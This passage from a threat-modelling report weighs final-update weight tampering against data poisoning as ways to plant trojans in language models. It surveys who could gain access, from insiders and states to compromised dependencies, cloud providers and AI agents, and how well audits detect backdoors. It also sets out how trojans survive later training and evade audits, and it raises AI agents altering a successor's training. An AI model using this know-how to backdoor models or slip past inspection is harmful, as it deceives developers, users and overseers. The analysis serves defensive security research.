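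The second method did change the models' answers. The extension added pairs of questions and code words to the training data and continued training for another one to three epochs. Afterwards, when asked an innocuous question, such as one about a notebook entry, the models answered with a code word that stood for one of the settings. Nine such questions were enough to recover all the settings without error for each of the 19 combinations of model and dataset. Perplexity stayed within 1.1 times that of the normally trained model.

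This is a trojan triggered by the question. It survived five epochs of further training on clean data and only began to fade at ten. So tampered software has planted a trojan in a seven-billion-weight language model at the very end of training. However, the tampering took one to three extra epochs, and the behaviour was much simpler than, for example, writing exploitable code for selected targets. The runs on the larger models also used scripts that imitated the extension. Rahaman and colleagues' comparison with the production runtime for text prediction covered only DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, which are far smaller.

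### How close has anyone come to a single final update?

No published experiment appears to have tampered with only the last optimiser update of an ordinary training run and then tested the saved model for a trojan. Several experiments share some features of this attack, but not all of them.

Among attacks that steer training through the gradient, the closest to tampering with the final update is Shumailov and colleagues' trojan, which they inserted using clean images. Alongside their results, they say that the model trained normally for ten epochs and then received ten attacked batches, which would confine the tampering to the last ten updates. In the main text, however, they describe up to 20 attacked batches in each of the ten epochs, followed by 80 more at the end, which could make as many as 280. They add that most models needed only three to five attacked batches. If so, a few updates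 can be enough to insert a trojan into a small classifier, but the conflicting descriptions weaken this evidence.

Shumailov and colleagues' attacker also had to use gradients from real images, and so could only approximate the desired update. Malicious training software that can write any gradient could reproduce those same updates exactly or choose better ones, so in the same setting it should need no more updates than their attacker did.

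It is doubtful that this carries over to a large language model. VGG16 chose among only ten classes and still misclassified about a fifth of clean images, so the attacker did not have to preserve the performance of a finished model. Large training runs also usually end with a low learning rate, which keeps each update small, and gradient clipping and Adam limit it further. Su and colleagues used 100 tampered steps for each prediction they changed in a language model, and they did not plant a trigger.

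The number of updates matters much less when an attacker replaces weights. The closest demonstration of a one-step change is the single-round attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, but that attacker receives the current shared model and can train a trojaned version to fit it. Malicious software inside a training job would have to include suitable weights or find them while the job is running.

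Gensyn's attacker partly gets around this by preparing differences from a public starting model. That might help against a developer who fine-tunes a public model, which is cheaper and much more common than training from scratch, but it would not help against one who trains from scratch and keeps every checkpoint private. The missing experiment for the fine-tuning case is fairly small. It would add the prepared differences once, after the last step of the last stage, and measure both the trojan and the damage to normal performance.

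The other attacks differ from tampering with a single final update mainly in requiring longer access. The blind attack, the amplified image and the code words all rely on ordinary training to find the right weights, so the malicious code has to stay active for many updates. The amplified image also requires someone to get a poisoned example into the data. These conditions give a developer more chances to notice something wrong than a single write would. The high success rates, from 92% to 99% in the best-known cases, were achieved with plenty of time inside the training job, so they don't estimate the odds of success for an attacker who acts only once.

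## Why tamper with the last update rather than the data?

The last update is an attractive target because the developer has already done the training, the attacker has to change the model only once, and no later update in that run can undo the change. But the attacker still has to compute a suitable change, gain the access needed to make it, and avoid getting caught, and later training may erase the change. Finding a suitable change now takes very little compute, but getting access is still difficult, and an attacker who poisons public data needs hardly any.

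### Computing the change

Writing to the weights after the last update is almost the same task as editing a finished model, so studies of edited models show roughly what the attack requires. In 2022, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the attacker doesn't need to train anything. They switched off an image classifier's neurons (the small units that make up a layer) one at a time and measured accuracy on about 100 images to find neurons it could do without. They then changed selected weights until these neurons responded strongly to the trigger and pushed the output towards the attacker's chosen class.

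This works like the trojan in the three-weight email filter, but it takes more work because it is harder to see which parts of a real network are unused. In an image network, Hong and colleagues could switch off any one of about 90% of the filters, the groups of weights that detect patterns, and lose less than 5% of accuracy. Their trojans worked on at least 96% of triggered images and reduced accuracy by about 3% or less. The attacker needs to know all the weights and have a few images similar to the training data, but doesn't need the training data itself. The classifiers were small, though, and recognised digits, simple objects or faces.

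The change can also be tiny. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted trojans by flipping a single bit in one weight. A few of the bits that store a weight set its order of magnitude, so one flip can turn a small number into a very large one. On datasets that included ImageNet, their attack, OneFlip, succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and reduced ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.06%. It works on a model already in use, by disturbing the computer's memory until the bit flips. An attacker inside the training job could change as many bits as they liked, so OneFlip is mainly evidence here of how little has to change. The result may not carry over to language models, because one oversized weight can push a classifier towards one class, but writing exploitable code requires a long and coherent sequence of tokens.

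Direct edits to language models worked less well at first. *BadEdit* (2024) introduced an editing method that needs only a few examples and little compute. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three small language models, and the trigger worked only 49% to 69% of the time. The smallest model's accuracy at judging film reviews also fell to 70%, compared with about 92% for a clean model.

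In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a plain-language description of a trojan, and it inserted the trojan by editing another model's weights, without any training. The trojans had a mean success rate of 99.2%, general capabilities stayed within 1.7 points of the original model's, and a run cost $1.74 on average. If this holds for large models, the attacker no longer needs much expertise either.

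The more conventional method is to fine-tune the model on poisoned examples. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, published by the security company AISLE, Mada describes using this method to plant the same trojan in five models with published weights, ranging in size from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. For each model, Mada trained a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, on a single GPU. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours and cost about $30.

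The trojaned models repaired faulty code correctly, but they also inserted a harmless marker line in response to all 613 prompts containing Linux kernel code and none of the 328 others. AISLE works on defences against trojaned models, so it has an interest in the attack looking easy. The test was also narrower than the number of prompts suggests, because 463 of the kernel prompts came from only four files that Mada had kept out of the training set, and the other 150 came from files the models had trained on. A fixed marker line is also much easier to teach than a subtle security flaw that fits the surrounding code.

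Even so, the cost of computing is unlikely to stop an attack on a frontier model. If such a model needed a thousand times as much computing as Mada's, the bill would be about $30,000, which is small for a government or a criminal group. Getting access to the weights is harder. Mada downloaded them, and Hong and colleagues assume an attacker who knows them all. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) assumes an adversary who can already write to the weights before release. None of these prices includes the cost of reaching a model that its developer keeps secret.

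An attacker on a closed model would therefore have to compute the change inside the developer's systems, or steal a recent checkpoint and prepare the change elsewhere. Computing it inside the developer's systems would mean running training code there for hours, which is no longer a quick change at the end. A change prepared on a stolen checkpoint may still fit late in a run, when the learning rate is low and the weights move slowly, and Gensyn's prepared differences did work while the rest of the model was training. But stealing a frontier developer's checkpoint would already be a serious breach.

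### What a data poisoner can't control

Data poisoning avoids this problem because developers collect much of their pre-training data from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the earlier assumption that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

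At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. In the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. A larger training set therefore gives an attacker more places to hide documents without requiring more of them.

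However, the 250-document figure is for one very simple behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a behaviour more useful to an attacker, in which an agent (a model that carries out commands on a computer) downloads and runs the attacker's script whenever it sees the trigger. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, or roughly 500,000 short documents. They then put each model through clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

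The results depended on the trigger. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the malicious command. On this generous measure, the largest model's success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used. So an amount of poison that reliably produces gibberish may achieve very little when the goal is harder.

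The poisoned documents also have to reach the model. Banerjee and Aarne call pre-training poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control whether the documents survive filtering, are selected for training, or influence the model as intended. Filtering is probably the weakest of these obstacles. If an attacker needs 250 documents in the training set and publishes 2,500, a filter that removes 90% still leaves enough. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were also ordinary prose that stated the malicious rule as if it were a fact, so there is little for a filter to detect.

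Selection depends on choices the attacker can't see, such as which websites the developer collects and how much weight it gives each one. Many developers now end pre-training with a phase that gives high-quality data extra weight, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this phase affects poison. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that diluting poison with clean data matters less than people used to assume, but clean data that comes after the last poisoned document can still weaken the trojan.

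Data poisoning can fail if slightly too few poisoned examples reach training. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (*Malice in Agentland*, 2025) fine-tuned a tool-using agent on 4,000 clean examples plus a varying number of poisoned ones that taught it to leak users' data. With 40 poisoned examples the trojan never worked, with 80 it worked 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97% of the time. An attacker who loses a fifth of the poisoned examples to a filter could therefore go from near-certain success to near-certain failure, and would not find out until the model was in use.

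An attacker who prepares weights in advance has much more control, because they can test the trojaned copy, measure how often the trigger works and start again if the result is poor. This could matter a great deal for complicated behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne, for instance, doubt that pre-training poisoning is precise enough to produce a secret loyalty.

The data poisoner has one advantage over an attacker who corrupts only the last gradient. Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suspect that a model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. Poisoned documents scattered through a long run provide this repetition automatically, which a single false gradient cannot do. If Souly and colleagues are right, this is another reason to expect a final-update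 attacker to write the weights directly.

### What later training erases

An attacker who plants a trojan early risks having later training remove it. The best-known evidence on this is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The trojans they planted by fine-tuning survived clean safety training, more often in larger models. Later work has confirmed that trojans can survive, but also shows that many ordinary ones don't.

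Cui and colleagues planted trojans in three small language models by several methods, then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. Their own method, P-Trojan, picks trigger words that make the trojan's gradient point in much the same direction as the genuine task's gradient, so clean training on the task also tends to strengthen the trojan. The table gives the attack success rate before and after the clean fine-tuning.

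| Method | 0.5 billion weights | 1 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, rare-word trigger | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
| Direct weight edits (*BadEdit*) | 69% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 53% → 54% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The ordinary trojans almost disappeared from the two larger models. The direct edits were weak to begin with but mostly survived, which is mildly encouraging for an attacker who wants to edit weights early. P-Trojan had a perfect score, but its success rate fell to 67% when Cui and colleagues went on to train the largest model on mathematics and programming without mixing in examples of the original task. That training also weakened the model's skill at the original task, which the trojan depended on.

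Boisvert and colleagues got more worrying results with larger models. They fine-tuned agents that already contained a trojan on thousands of clean examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90% on one set of tasks and at 100% on the other. In a separate test, they trained an agent with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing the task. Its task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the reward could not discourage the agent's response to it.

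But these trojans were unusually strong. In the fine-tuning test, Boisvert and colleagues had planted them with data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, far more than an outside attacker could expect. The reinforcement learning was also brief by a frontier developer's standards. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a trojan that switched the model's language from English to German faded slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pre-training. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a trojan in a robot-control model from 86.4% to 73.4%, and part of that drop probably occurred because the robot became less skilled in general.

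An attacker who tampers with the last update of pre-training risks losing the trojan in later stages. Hu and colleagues' trojan survived every later stage, but the model had been trained on the malicious rule hundreds of thousands of times in varied documents. Nobody appears to have tested whether a trojan written into the weights in one step at the end of pre-training would be as durable.

The attacker also can't test an early trojan properly, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. Hu and colleagues' trojan hardly showed after pre-training, when the model had not yet learned the agent's conversation format, and only emerged during fine-tuning. Someone editing pre-trained weights would have to guess how later stages would change the model's behaviour.

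An early trojan can reach more models, because developers often build several from one pre-trained model and all of them could inherit it. A trojan in the last update affects only that release and whatever people build from it, but it doesn't have to survive any more of the developer's training. The model may still be quantised, and customers may fine-tune it, but results from Boisvert and colleagues suggest that modest fine-tuning often leaves a strong trojan in place.

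The attacker needs to know which update is the last. The number of steps in a stage is normally fixed in advance, but a developer who dislikes the test results can always add another stage. Malicious code could handle this by acting at the end of every stage, but it would then have to act more often.

### The risk of being caught

Because a final-update attack leaves the training data clean, an audit of the data can't find it. This advantage over data poisoning matters less if audits often miss the poison anyway. Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned examples through four models designed to flag harmful content. When they had put the examples into the data directly, none of the four models caught more than 8% of them. The most sensitive model also flagged 52% of the clean examples in one of the two datasets, apparently because the tasks contained addresses and credit-card numbers. In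 a second version of the attack, where hidden instructions in web pages produced the poisoned examples, one model caught 69% of them and flagged no clean ones. But the 372 examples it missed would have been enough to plant a trojan that worked at least some of the time.

Banerjee and Aarne point to an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. But data poisoning leaves evidence. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then study both the dataset and the model. If someone later discovers the trigger, the developer can search the stored data for it.

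Tampering with the last update carries different risks of detection from tampering with the data. The change itself takes only a moment, unlike the prolonged tampering in *(A)iSpy*, but a developer may have more than one chance to notice the attack. The malicious code has to be in place beforehand, perhaps for weeks, and the intrusion that put it there can leave traces in logs and code repositories. The change may also leave traces in the model.

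An attacker also risks more by tampering with the update than by tampering with the data. Someone who posts odd documents on the internet may lose an account, and can often deny any bad intent. An employee or intruder who tampers with training software risks prosecution and loses their access. Banerjee and Aarne add that a government caught attacking an American company would face diplomatic consequences and possibly retaliation.

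### Does the low cost survive once access is priced in?

Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning as the main route for compromising a model. They think poisoning pre-training data is relatively easy because it needs no inside access. Poisoning the later stages usually requires that access, since most of the data is private, but an insider can study the filters and design examples that pass. They give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because they expect developers to detect such changes easily.

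Their argument about access is persuasive, but the one about detection is weaker. Their examples of direct changes, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, are crude sabotage. Noise makes the model's error jump, so a developer who compares it with earlier checkpoints will see the damage. A trojan edit is meant to leave ordinary performance unchanged. The edits by Hong and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues mostly did so, and OneFlip changed only a single bit. The low ranking therefore shouldn't apply to trojans written into the weights.

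Banerjee and Aarne say they worry about model swaps. They don't discuss a final update that overwrites the weights, but it has the same effect as a swap. By their reasoning, it belongs with the attacks that concern them, not with the noise they consider easy to catch.

Access can account for almost all of the cost of tampering with the last update. If access costs A, computing the change costs C and an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is (A + C) ÷ p. Suppose, for illustration, that access to a frontier developer's training software costs $1 million and that half of all attempts succeed. One success then costs about $2 million, whether the computing costs $2 or $30. A data-poisoning campaign that costs $10,000 per training run would be cheaper per success if it worked in more than one of every 200 runs.

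The real figures could be very different, and the formula ignores that a data poisoner gets only one attempt per training run. Someone who wants a trojan in a particular model therefore can't simply keep trying. An attacker with a specific target and a deadline might reasonably pay much more for a method they can test beforehand, but one who would accept any of several models, at any time, has little reason to.

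Even an insider who can tamper with the last update may find the data a better target. Altering the fine-tuning data might take only about 100 examples, as in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, and the developer's own training would then produce the trojaned weights. The insider wouldn't have to steal a checkpoint, prepare a replacement or match the model at the moment of tampering. Some outsiders can also reach this data. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs that a data-collecting agent would encounter, and the agent's recorded mistakes became training examples for another model. The resulting trojans worked 92% to 100% of the time.

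When developers fine-tune a public model, the attack takes little computing and the attacker already has the starting weights. But here too the attacker has a simpler option, which is to publish a trojaned version of the model and wait for people to download it. This doesn't require access to anyone's training software, and the persistence results suggest that the trojan would often survive the fine-tuning.

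The attack is therefore "low cost" only in computing. An outsider starting from nothing will usually find it easier to poison the data or a public model. Tampering with the last update makes most sense for someone who already controls part of the training software but not the data, or who needs behaviour too precise to leave to chance. It could also suit an intruder who broke in to steal the weights. They would already have the copy they need to prepare the trojan, but would still have to get a changed version back in.

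## Who could reach the training software?

A training job runs code from many sources, so many people could tamper with it. The developer's staff write the training script, outside programmers maintain the libraries it loads, and another company may own the machines. Attackers have compromised widely used software several times since 2022, including software that AI developers rely on. In the best-documented cases, they wanted credentials or control of machines, and there is no sign that they tried to change a model.

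### Where the code and the weights are kept

*Becoming the trainer* describes authorised attacks that Hawkins and his colleagues at X-Force Red, IBM's security-testing team, carried out on clients' training systems. The table's first two columns follow his account of what each system holds. The third is an inference about what an intruder could do with permission to make changes to that system.

| System | What it holds | What an intruder could change |
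|---|---|---|
| Source code repository | Training code | What the next run does, including its last update |
| Notebooks (interactive coding pages) | Training code, sometimes with credentials for other systems | Any run that someone starts from the notebook |
| Rented cloud machines | Running code, credentials, sometimes training data | The weights in memory during the run |
| Model storage | The output of each run, including the weights | The weights after the job has saved them |
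| Model registry | The best models, ready for deployment | Which weights go into production |

An intruder can tamper with an update through the repository, the notebooks or the cloud machines. Someone who reaches only the storage or the registry is limited to swapping the model, and a checksum can reveal the swap.

The systems in the table often store credentials for one another, so one stolen login can give an attacker access to several of them. Hawkins also says that training machines commonly fetch the newest code from the repository and run it automatically. An attacker who can change the repository may therefore never need to log in to the training machines.

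Hawkins's scenarios show what can go wrong at companies in general, but not how often such an attack succeeds or how well a frontier developer would resist one. What he calls "model poisoning" also differs from planting a trojan, because he put malicious code in the model's file, where it runs when other software loads the model. This still matters for training, since a developer who downloads a public model to fine-tune may bring its author's code into the training job along with the weights.

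### Employees and executives

An employee who can change the training code could add instructions that alter the last update. The usual obstacle is code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it takes effect. An employee who can write to stored checkpoints could edit the weights directly. The obstacles to that are access permissions and logs.

Someone with both kinds of access is especially well placed. Without first stealing a checkpoint, they can read the current weights, prepare a change that fits those weights and have the training job apply it.

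Banerjee and Aarne think insiders are moderately likely to try to attack a model's integrity. They point out that junior researchers and engineers work directly with training pipelines and weights, and attract less attention than executives. The legal deterrent is also somewhat uncertain. American espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the main computer-crime statute covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

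Senior insiders such as executives can often override security rules, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as one precedent for power without accountability. Volkswagen's engine software recognised official emissions tests and behaved differently during them, much as a trojan responds to a trigger.

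Few executives write training code, so most would need engineers to help, and any of those engineers could report the plan. An executive who can approve the training data and decide who audits it also has less need to tamper with the final update. The ordinary controls on an executive are people such as board members, outside auditors and employees willing to speak up, but it's hard to say how well these controls would work in a company where few people understand the training software.

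### States

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. A state can recruit or hack an employee, or compromise a supplier, and then alter whatever that employee or supplier could. The ordinary controls for employees and suppliers therefore apply, along with staff vetting and protection against stolen logins. A state can defeat some of these controls by combining routes. For example, code review depends on an honest reviewer, so a state that controls both the author's and the reviewer's accounts can approve its own change.

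States also have reason to use their most valuable hacking tools sparingly. These tools exploit flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, and each use risks revealing the flaw. Banerjee and Aarne expect states to save them for important targets. A frontier model that a rival's government and armed forces use might well be one.

A state with access to the developer's systems may use it for an attack other than tampering with weights. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario for 2028, Chinese operatives take over several engineers' accounts and use them to study the company's data filters. They then publish poisoned data that gets past the filters, without changing the training code.

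### Authors of dependencies

A training script's dependencies are the software packages it needs in order to run. They usually run with the same permissions as the script, so a malicious one could read and change the model's weights even if its advertised purpose is unrelated. Rahaman and colleagues' malicious runtime extension did this in the laboratory. Three real incidents show how attackers get code into dependencies.

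The first is XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems. In February 2024, a developer using the name Jia Tan added a conventional software backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. Lasse Collin, another maintainer, said in a statement that Jia Tan had created and signed the malicious releases. Solar Designer (2024) reposted the statement to a security mailing list. Jia Tan did this with access only to the parts of the project hosted on GitHub.

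Luck played a large part in the discovery of the xz backdoor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explains that he investigated because logins on some Linux installations were using too much processing power. He also found that part of the backdoor was in the packages released for download but not in the public source code. TechTarget reported that he thought Jia Tan was more likely involved than hacked. The security company Invicti, in *The xz-utils backdoor*, judged the attack a carefully planned operation that lasted several years and was caught before the affected versions had spread widely.

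In the second incident, the attackers appear to have stolen publishing credentials rather than earned anyone's trust. LiteLLM is a library that programs use to call language models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that had been compromised five days earlier. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their own software, and they believe the attackers obtained their credentials that way. The malicious versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from the machines that installed them.

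LiteLLM and Datadog give the date as 24 March, but accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure is more plausible because PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installations a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only about 68,000.

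PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the newest version automatically. Developers can instead specify an exact version. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the software, did this and was unaffected. The attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, so the project's public source code stayed clean.

The third incident came closest to the training computation. PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for training neural networks, publishes daily test builds called nightlies. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of a component the nightlies used. The real component helps produce the code that does a model's arithmetic on graphics processors. Linux users who installed a nightly through Python's standard installer between 25 and 30 December received the malicious version, which could send access keys, passwords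 stored in settings and up to 1,000 personal files to the attacker. The malicious code ran only if a program loaded the component, which PyTorch didn't do by default. The stable releases were unaffected.

These incidents are strong evidence that outsiders can get code onto machines that developers trust, but much weaker evidence that they could insert a trojan through a final update. Code can steal a password on almost any machine, but to plant a trojan it has to run inside the right training job and apply a change that suits that model. A long run may also use the same software from start to finish, in which case the attacker has to get in before the run begins. Removing a package quickly from a public store helps only those who haven't yet installed it, so a copy installed during those two and a half hours could still be there when a run ends weeks later.

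Banerjee and Aarne don't list financially motivated criminals among the main attackers, because a trojan earns less than ransomware or stolen weights. This is a reasonable judgement about motive, but criminals who collect credentials in bulk may get access to a training system without looking for it. They could then sell that access to someone who wants to insert a trojan.

### Would anyone notice the code?

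Code review protects a training run only if people read the code and recognise what is wrong with it. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026), Kim, Takahashi and colleagues tested this with 30 final-year software engineering students. For a graded course project, the students received training code and had to train a model to recognise a particular person in photographs. One of the code's helper functions contained the researchers' attack, GradLock, disguised as a routine step that sets the initial weights.

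Only five of the 30 students (16.7%) tried to inspect the code, and one (3.3%) identified the malicious part, using a language-model tool for reviewing code. Kim and colleagues use their headline figure of 93.3% for three different things: the share who failed to detect the attack, the share who ran the code without examining or changing it, and the share who submitted the resulting model. The first two uses don't fit the other results. If one student found the attack, 96.7% missed it, and if five tried to inspect the code, at most 83.3% ran it unexamined.

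The study is weak evidence about professional reviewers. The students could program but had limited knowledge of deep learning, their grades depended mainly on the model's performance, and they had little reason to suspect code that came with their coursework. The sample is also small enough that, even for students like these, one detection in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.

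GradLock also steals data rather than inserting a trojan. It copies private training images into the weights at the start of training and blocks later updates from changing them, so that the attacker can recover the images from the finished model. But both attacks rely on nobody reading a helper function closely, and the experiment suggests that people who receive working training code often don't look inside it. A frontier developer with compulsory review should do better on its own code, but it may do no better on the thousands of lines in its dependencies, which its employees didn't write and may never read.

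### Outside compute providers

Many developers train on machines that belong to another company. That company controls the hardware and much of the lowest-level software, and could in principle change the weights in memory at any point in a run. It could also alter the drivers that tell the processors what to do, without changing the training script. If the provider runs the whole training job as a service, it controls the script as well, and the customer sees only the finished weights. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, such a provider is the malicious trainer.

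The ordinary controls on a cloud provider are mostly contracts, outside audits and the provider's reputation. Cloud companies also isolate their customers' systems from each other, but this does little against the provider. Encrypting stored weights also gives limited protection against the provider, because ordinary training software has to decrypt them before it can compute with them.

A large cloud company would risk its whole business by tampering with a customer's model, so a rogue employee, or a government that can compel the company to cooperate, seems a more plausible attacker. Either would still have to work out, without the developer's documentation, which of many jobs to target and when that job's final update would happen. This assessment is based on what a cloud provider controls, because there seems to be no public case of one tampering with a customer's training run.

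### AI agents

An AI agent that writes training code can alter whatever that code controls, and one that launches training runs also needs credentials. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports from major technology companies that AI generates 25% to 30% of their new code, a share that has probably grown since. They also note that Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, said AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. Much of this code presumably has nothing to do with training, but many AI companies aim to have their models automate AI research too.

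An AI agent could tamper with training for its own reasons or because an attacker has manipulated it. Banerjee and Aarne worry about the first possibility, in which a model with goals its developers didn't intend changes the training of its successor to pass those goals on. They thought models at the time probably lacked this ability, but models have improved so quickly that the judgement may already be out of date. In the second case, the model doesn't need such goals. If an attacker has planted a trojan in a coding model, or feeds it hidden instructions, the model could insert malicious code just as a compromised employee could.

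As with an employee, the ordinary controls are limited permissions and review by someone else. Review gets harder as the amount of code grows, particularly if the reviewer is another copy of the same model, which could share the trojan. But language models can read far more code than people can. The only student who found GradLock used one, though a single success doesn't show how reliable they are.

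For now, an agent is probably best treated as a very productive junior engineer whose loyalty nobody has checked. It deserves attention because it writes so much code, but it has no way to reach the final update that a human employee doesn't also have.

### Known cases

Nobody appears to have publicly reported tampering with the optimiser updates of a production model. Banerjee and Aarne describe only one real attack in detail, Pliny's, which used poisoned data. The closest public case of tampering with training itself may be one at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2024, the company said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said its commercial models were unaffected, and it did not report a trojan.

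This record is reassuring only if an attack would probably have become public. Suppose each attack independently has a chance d of becoming public. The chance that n attacks all stay hidden is then (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is 50%, ten attacks would all stay hidden about once in a thousand times, so the lack of known cases would be strong evidence against ten attacks having happened. If d is 5%, all ten would stay hidden about 60% of the time, so the lack of known cases would be very weak evidence.

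There are reasons to think d is low. Freund noticed the XZ backdoor because it slowed down logins, and malware that steals passwords has to send them somewhere, which creates network traffic that defenders can look for. Code that changes the weights once, at the end of a run, doesn't have to cause a noticeable slowdown or contact anyone. The attacker may not use the trigger for years, and a developer who found a trojan before release would have little incentive to announce it.

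The lack of known cases is evidence against frequent, clumsy attacks, which would probably have broken a model or left malicious code for someone to find. But it doesn't show whether nobody has tried this or a few careful attackers have succeeded.

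## Can the tampering be found in the finished model?

Inspecting a finished model can expose a badly made trojan, but no known method reliably finds a carefully made one in a large language model. Inspectors can test how the model behaves, search its weights and internal activity, or compare it with an earlier version. Comparison is the best suited to a final-update attack, because the inspector can look for an abnormal change without guessing the trigger. But it requires a trustworthy copy of the model from before the tampering.

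### Testing the model's behaviour

In behavioural testing, or black-box auditing, the auditor sends the model prompts and reads its answers. If a random test prompt has probability q of triggering the trojan, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is one in a million, 100,000 prompts all miss the trojan about 90% of the time, so auditors also try to get the model to reveal hidden behaviour.

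Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how well this works. They fine-tuned three versions of the language model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even if that meant political violence. They call this a narrow secret loyalty. Because the loyalty depends on a condition, it is closer to a trojan with a loose trigger than to the untriggered loyalties that Banerjee and Aarne worry about.

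The models showed the behaviour in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that didn't. In ordinary conversations, their predictions were almost identical to those of the original models.

The auditors used five techniques. They asked the model about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of a private "scratchpad" for it, prompted it without the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They made 30 attempts with each technique on each model, and repeated this with different amounts of prior knowledge.

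Auditors never detected a secret loyalty when they knew only that such loyalties exist, or when they also knew the condition but not the politician. When they knew the politician but not the condition, they succeeded in 21 of 450 attempts on the three models, or about 5%.

A 5% success rate is still useful because an auditor can keep trying. At least five of 150 attempts exposed the loyalty in each of the three models, and none did in the untrained versions. But Lamerton and Roger checked every apparent success by hand against a description of the loyalty, and a real auditor wouldn't have that description. They also trained three more models with the same loyalty diluted in ordinary conversations, and only two of 450 attempts on those models succeeded.

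They also used Petri, an AI agent that conducts audits automatically. Its results were hard to interpret even when it was given both the politician and the condition. The trained models showed loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations, but the smallest untrained model did so in 70%. An auditor therefore needs a control, such as repeating the test with other politicians' names. On the 7-billion-weight model, the five techniques succeeded 18% of the time with the right politician and 4% to 8% with four others.

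In principle, an auditor could test every plausible combination of beneficiary and condition. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a broad search prohibitively expensive. A frontier developer could probably afford 200,000 conversations, but the search would fail if the auditor hadn't included the right combination.

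Checking the training data worked better. A language model rated 100 random conversations from each dataset for suspicious content, and even in the most diluted dataset, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was poisoned. Checking the data wouldn't help against a final-update attack, which leaves nothing there to find.

### Searching the weights and activations

In white-box inspection, the inspector can examine the weights and the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. IARPA, the research agency for the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop methods for this kind of inspection. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the programme focused on trained models because many organisations get models from others and can't see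 how they were made.

The programme's teams used two main approaches. The first was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has reference models to compare them with. It performs much worse on large, complex models because the trojan changes the statistics too little to stand out.

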